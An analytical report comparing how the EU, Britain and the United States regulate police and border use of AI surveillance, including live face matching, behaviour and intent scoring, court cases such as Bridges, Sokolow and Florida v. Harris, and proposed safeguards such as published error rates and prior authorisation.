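Critics of the Act can point to uses that its bans do not cover. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* describes the exceptions for police and border control, including live face matching in cases of serious crime. Employers generally may not use emotion recognition on their staff, but authorities may use lie detectors on people seeking entry, who have little power to refuse. Border and police systems are listed in the non-public part of the register, so outsiders cannot see which systems exist or their providers' own estimates of accuracy.

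Defenders reply that a use the AI Act permits may still be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the bans can break other laws, such as the GDPR. The fine over the Greek camp systems is an example. Data protection law can punish poor preparation, but it does not give the public the numbers needed to judge whether a system works.

The opposite complaint is that the rules are too strict and cost too much. The ban on most live face matching means police will miss wanted people whom the software could have found, including some wanted for offences that matter a great deal to their victims. Companies and authorities also have to produce a lot of documentation for high-risk systems. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the 2026 amendments cite implementation problems and the need to avoid overlapping or inconsistent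 supervision.

The complaint about documentation is reasonable where two laws require the same assessment, and the amendments now let authorities reuse the work. The complaint is less persuasive when applied to testing, because a police force needs to know a system's error rates before buying it, whatever the law requires. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, the Commission also resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk category broadly.

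The loss of arrests is a real drawback of the limits on face matching. But the limits also mean that far fewer people can be put on a live watchlist, and shorter watchlists produce fewer false matches. Police can still search recorded footage for suspects in less serious crimes. At London's current error rates, false matches are too rare to determine whether the limits are worthwhile, so the answer depends mostly on how much one values the privacy of the millions of people whose faces the cameras would otherwise scan.

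## Legal limits in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. British courts have asked whether police rules make it clear enough where cameras may scan faces and whom police may look for. American courts mostly examine whether officers had good enough reason for what they did after an alert.

### Britain's patchwork and the Bridges case

Police in England and Wales use live face matching under their general common law powers. Equality, human rights and data protection laws limit those powers, and police guidance adds detail. The Home Office calls these rules a patchwork and estimates that a Croydon resident would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local police policies to understand why cameras may scan faces on their high street. Under the national guidance, a superintendent, or an inspector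 in urgent cases, authorises each deployment.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first major challenge after South Wales Police used live face matching near him on a shopping street and at a protest. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and only as far as necessary and proportionate. The first condition requires rules that are public, make the use of the power predictable and protect against arbitrary decisions. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the South Wales rules fell short because they left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras.

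The court found two further breaches, as the campaign group Privacy International (2026) notes in its response to the Home Office consultation. South Wales Police had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment. It had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer kept its training data secret. A force that bought software to score behaviour would have the same duty, and the vendor's trade secrets would not excuse it from finding out whether, for example, disabled people set off more alerts.

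The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It considered the effect on him negligible and refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. But the software had not flagged him, and someone whom police had stopped several times because of false alerts would have a much stronger case.

### The challenge by Thompson and Carlo

Shaun Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo brought the second major challenge. London police had stopped Thompson after a false match. The software had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026). An officer comparing the two faces by eye could easily have made the same mistake.

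The claim did not concern the rules in force when police stopped Thompson. It challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, more than six months later. That policy allows live face matching in three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure
- where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person is likely to be

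Thompson and Carlo argued that this still let officers use the cameras across large parts of London. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed their claim. It held that the rules on watchlists, locations and authorisation, taken together, limited officers' discretion, which the rules in Bridges had not done. The claimants had objected that police could designate a crime hotspot based on "operational experience". The court took this to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience rather than one officer's hunch.

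In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) considers that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. The court also refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness, because they did not help it decide whether the policy was lawful. The judgment therefore leaves open whether police could lawfully use a system that was nearly always wrong.

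Police may find it harder to meet the test of clarity with a threat score than with a watchlist. They can write down who belongs on a watchlist. For behaviour detection, they could list the movements that count, such as a kick, and publish the threshold. For anomaly detection, they could do neither meaningfully, because nobody can state in advance what will trigger an alert.

### Should a new law cover inferential technology?

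In a consultation open from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, the Home Office asked whether a new law should cover inferential technology as well as face matching. One possible use of inferential technology was to help police spot behaviour associated with crime or suicidal intent. In its *Options assessment*, the Home Office promised only to consider including such tools.

Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism and state threat legislation, agreed that current law gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. But in his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6*, he urged caution about passing a single detailed statute, because some AI inference may differ little in principle from old-fashioned detective work, and a broad law could stifle techniques that other professions take for granted. He suggested that a regulator could issue provisional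 permissions for new tools, evaluate the results and then decide whether to extend them. The French trial of event detection worked in a similar way and produced rare public data on errors. It also shows the risk of provisional permissions, because the French parliament extended the trial after inconclusive results. A provisional permission would be safer if it lapsed unless the tool met a standard set in advance.

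Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) propose stricter control in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*. They would make it an offence to carry out a regulated activity without meeting conditions based on its risk. Software that infers violent behaviour in real time would be high-risk. Before police could use it, a regulator would have to approve the science, certify the product and authorise the particular use. The researchers expect emotion detection and polygraphs to fail this process because the science is unsound. They also interviewed police officers and found a "worrying susceptibility" to vendors who repackage basic tools as bespoke AI.

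Their proposal is much stricter than the European Commission's draft guidelines, which would leave most software for detecting fights outside the high-risk category. Big Brother Watch (2026) nevertheless recommends the EU's AI Act as a baseline, and wants the British law to cover shops and other private users too. It reports that eight British railway stations tested Amazon software between 2022 and 2024 to analyse passengers' age, gender and emotions. A British copy of the EU Act would not have banned these trials, because the Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education.

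Privacy International would ban inferential technology, along with live face matching. It argues that emotion recognition is scientifically flawed and that false assumptions about people's thoughts can harm them. The record of the border projects supports this argument against software that infers emotion or intent. The argument is weaker against software that detects when someone has collapsed, which the Home Office also calls inferential. The Paris software detected collapses poorly, but an officer can check such an alert by looking at the screen.

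JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposes a test of scientific validity that would exclude pseudo-scientific tools without banning the whole category. It also wants each deployment to be tied to reasonable suspicion, and the riskiest uses to require independent permission in advance.

The respondents disagree about how the law should keep up with technology. Privacy International wants the law to list the technologies it covers, so that Parliament would have to amend the list to add a new one. Oswald's team and JUSTICE would define the law's scope by what a tool does. A list gives Parliament more control, but police could use a new kind of scoring software without specific rules until Parliament acted. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) suggests putting general rules in an Act and detailed ones in secondary legislation, which is quicker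 to change.

They also differ over who should enforce the rules. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) calls for data protection law to remain central. Hall doubts that the Information Commissioner would be an ideal sole regulator, because a camera can make people feel watched or suspected even if it records nothing.

### The government's plans

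On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" used by the police and other public bodies. The phrase "similar technologies" is broad enough to include inferential tools.

A new regulator would monitor compliance. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government also plans to introduce one statutory code of practice for police and another for businesses, and to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government's response calls for proper evaluation, sound science and continuing review.

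The Home Office says the plans would let police use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. That condition is easy to meet, since a wanted person could be in any busy shopping street. JUSTICE's test of reasonable suspicion would be stricter. The rule would not work for behaviour detection, which has no list of wanted people.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable. He also questioned how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator would have enough resources. The Police Reform Bill is to contain the new rules, but as of 17 November the government had not yet laid it before Parliament. On 25 November, the Home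 Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that MPs would examine whether new police technologies deliver the intended benefits.

### Can an alert justify a stop in the United States?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police may watch anyone in public and may question someone who is free to walk away. To detain a person briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, a standard the Supreme Court set in Terry v. Ohio (1968). It requires specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. Courts consider all the circumstances together and do not express either standard as a percentage.

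A threat score can therefore direct an officer's attention without legal difficulty. It is less clear whether it can justify a stop, but the US Supreme Court has ruled on a low-tech equivalent, the "drug courier profile", a list of traits agents looked for at airports. In Reid v. Georgia (1980), the traits included arriving early in the morning from Fort Lauderdale with little luggage. The Court held that these described "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers" and could not justify a stop.

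In United States v. Sokolow (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for plane tickets, seemed to be using a false name and had flown from Honolulu to Miami for only two days. The fact that he also fitted a profile did not invalidate the stop, but the agents had to be able to state the facts that made them suspicious. An officer who knew only that software had given someone a score of 90% could not state any such facts.

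Whether a search is lawful also depends on how reliable the alert is. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police found him and the gun, but the US Supreme Court held the search unlawful because a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality" as well as in its description of the person. A gun alert from a school camera is better evidence than an anonymous call because it comes with a picture, as long as someone checks the picture carefully.

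In United States v. Rickmon (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a car stop that police in Peoria, Illinois, made minutes after an automated gunshot alert from acoustic sensors. The court's reasons were that police had also received emergency calls and that the car was the only one the officer saw leaving the area. It doubted that a single sensor alert would have been enough to justify the stop.

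A database match can be stronger grounds for a stop than a behaviour score. In Kansas v. Glover (2020), the US Supreme Court allowed a deputy to stop a car because records showed that its owner's driving licence had been revoked, although the deputy had not seen who was driving. A face match with a wanted person is similar because it points to a specific legal reason for the stop, which a high score for aimless turning in a station does not.

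### Wider powers at the border

Border officers may search a traveller's luggage or car at a port of entry without any suspicion. They need reasonable suspicion for more intrusive measures, such as holding someone they believe has swallowed drugs. Officers could therefore search a traveller's bag because of a movement or deception score, even if the score was no more accurate than chance.

These powers are narrower inland. Border Patrol agents may briefly question everyone at a fixed checkpoint, but a roving patrol needs reasonable suspicion to stop a car. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that apparent Mexican ancestry alone does not meet that standard.

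United States v. Arvizu (2002) is probably the most helpful precedent for supporters of scoring software. After a sensor detected traffic on a remote Arizona road, a Border Patrol agent saw a minivan slow down. The driver sat stiffly and the children in the back waved mechanically. An appeals court had dismissed most of these signs as innocent, but the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider them together and upheld the stop. Scoring software also adds up signs that mean little individually, but the agent could explain why these signs mattered on that road at that hour. Slowing down and sitting stiffly may also both come from nervousness about a patrol car, so adding them together may count the same evidence twice.

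### What a drug-sniffing dog can teach about software

Florida v. Harris (2013) concerned how courts should judge the reliability of a drug-detection dog's alert. A sheriff's deputy stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate, and the dog signalled that it smelled drugs. The deputy found none of the drugs the dog was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court ruled that prosecutors had to produce the dog's field records, including any false alerts.

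The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Field records leave out most misses, because police rarely search a car if the dog does not react. They may also overstate false alerts, since the dog may have smelled drugs that were in the car earlier or that the officer failed to find. In a controlled test, the tester knows where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court may presume that its alert gives probable cause for a search. The defendant may still challenge the test or point to the dog's field record.

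The argument about misses applies equally to software, which is why Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested live matching with volunteers.

The analogy is weaker for false alerts, because a controlled test cannot show what share of alerts will be right in the field. Suppose a certified dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. If officers use it only on cars they already suspect, and a quarter of these contain drugs, 86% of its alerts will be right. If they use it to check every parked car in a town where one in 1,000 contains drugs, less than 2% of its alerts will be right. Surveillance software checks everyone who passes, so a court that relied on its test certificate could greatly overestimate the chance that an alert was right.

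The Court's reason for distrusting field records also applies less to video. Nobody can check afterwards whether an empty car had smelled of drugs, but a reviewer can replay a clip and see that a supposed punch was a hug. Software can also log every alert automatically. Courts assessing behaviour or gun detection would learn most by using controlled tests to measure the miss rate and field records to measure the share of alerts that were false.

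Software that scores intent is harder to certify because testers cannot give a traveller a hostile intention the way they can hide cocaine in a car. Rashidi's results on unfamiliar scenes also suggest that certification with one set of cameras may be of little use for another.

### Drivers flagged by their journeys

The US Border Patrol already uses software to find people to stop, though it scores vehicles' journeys, not people on video. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes the programme, which the Associated Press revealed in 2025. The software scans records from automatic number plate readers, labels vehicles suspicious because of their driving patterns and flags them for a stop. In September 2025, an officer who claimed to be with the FBI pulled over a woman on a road trip through several states and told her her driving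 pattern had been flagged. The ACLU has listed similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

Laperruque calls this "synthetic suspicion", meaning that AI creates the justification for police action and replaces evidence and human review. For example, an immigration officer testified that a tool called ELITE had provided the lead for a raid. The officer did not know what data the tool's recommendations came from, and so could not have explained them the way the agents in Sokolow had to explain their suspicions.

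Police may also conceal the software's role by giving a different reason for the stop, a practice called parallel construction. Laperruque reports that the true reason for several stops came out only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. This is easy under US law because a stop for a genuine traffic offence is lawful whatever the officer's real motive (Whren v. United States, 1996). An officer can follow a flagged car until the driver forgets to signal, and a judge may never ask whether the flag was reliable. But police need reasonable suspicion to prolong the stop to look for drugs (Rodriguez v. United States, 2015), which gives defence lawyers a chance to ask about the software.

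Laperruque's examples show that these stops happen, but not how often they lead police to a crime. Supporters could argue that software that uses only routes is fairer than agents who judge drivers by their appearance. To test this, outsiders would need to know whom the software flagged and what police found.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, assess its likely effects, train its operators, ensure human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances, and national security systems are exempt.

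An agency could avoid the duties by arguing that a score only prompts an officer to look more closely and so is not a "principal basis" for a decision. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission rejects a similar argument about human involvement.

The Department of Homeland Security must publish its AI inventory, and a 2002 law requires privacy impact assessments for systems that collect personal information about the public, with exceptions for security. Neither the inventory nor the assessments have to include error rates. The budget office's 2024 rules required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to certain decisions against them, but the 2025 rules that replaced them do not include notice among the minimum duties.

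A Homeland Security directive of January 2025 barred staff from using AI output as the sole basis for an arrest or search. Immigration and Customs Enforcement may not be following that principle. Laperruque quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who reported that agency officials consider a match in their face recognition app "definitive". An officer may then ignore evidence of citizenship, such as a birth certificate.

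The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can punish companies for poor testing or false claims. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had not tested the accuracy of its software before using it or tracked its false matches, and those matches led staff to accuse innocent customers. In 2024 the commission accused Evolv, whose scanners Nashville's schools now use, of overstating how well the scanners detect weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

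### State limits

Some states have stricter rules for faces and number plates. Under a 2025 Virginia law, an alert from a plate reader is not by itself reasonable suspicion. Before stopping the car, an officer must confirm that it matches the database entry or have independent grounds. This check catches a misread plate, but it would not show that a journey flagged as suspicious was innocent.

Maryland does not allow police to use a face match as the only evidence for probable cause. Washington State generally requires a warrant or court order for live or continuing face surveillance. In New Hampshire, police must delete most licence plate records within three minutes, which leaves little history of journeys for software to analyse.

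These laws do not bind federal agencies, and most do not cover software that detects behaviour or objects. Maryland's limits on face recognition, for example, did not apply to the gun alert at Kenwood High School.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | London police publish false alerts; Privacy International wants a legal duty to publish misidentifications, and JUSTICE wants results by group | No general federal duty |
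| Independent testing | The government promises tests for bias; Oswald and colleagues want a regulator to certify high-risk tools | Agencies are responsible for testing their own high-impact tools |
| Permission in advance | A senior officer authorises live face matching; Privacy International wants a judge to authorise any face recognition that remains legal | A few states require a court order for live face surveillance |
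| Corroboration before a stop | An officer decides whether to act on a face match | Reasonable suspicion, except at the border; Virginia has a specific rule for plate readers |
| Notice and redress | Privacy International wants disclosure to people arrested because of face recognition | Federal agencies must offer appeals where appropriate |

Tests for bias alone would not reveal a high share of false alerts, because software could be wrong in 99% of its alerts and still treat every group equally. A useful public record would state how many people were scanned, how many alerts there were, how many were wrong and what officers then did. Oswald and colleagues add that counting arrests is too simple a measure of success because it ignores costs and what else the officers could have done.

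Independent tests are expensive. People working in criminal justice told Oswald's team in interviews that a rigorous evaluation could take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts police forces to rely on the vendor's assurances. A central regulator could test a product once for all 43 forces in England and Wales, though each force would still need to check how the product performed on its own cameras.

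Prior authorisation could make police consider the base rate before switching a system on. A judge or regulator could ask how many real threats police expected, how many false alerts would result and what would happen to the people flagged. Privacy International would allow urgent deployments to start without a judge's approval if police applied for it within 48 hours. Police could still respond fairly quickly, but the cameras might scan tens of thousands of people in that time.

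When threats are rare, an alert needs strong corroboration. In the earlier station example, an alert is right 0.9% of the time. To raise that to one chance in three, an officer would need independent evidence about 55 times as common among threats as among harmless people. An identity document can be that decisive for a face match, but looking nervous when a police officer approaches cannot.

People can challenge an alert only if they know about it. Privacy International wants police to disclose the software's score, the image they used and the reason for the deployment to people they detain, arrest and charge. People whom police stop and release should get it too, since they are the most likely to have been wrongly flagged. In the United States, even people who know about an alert may struggle to get damages. In Egbert v. Boule (2022), a case against a Border Patrol agent, the Supreme Court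 made it very difficult to sue individual federal officers for damages over constitutional violations. People can still sue the federal government under a separate law, but with many exceptions.
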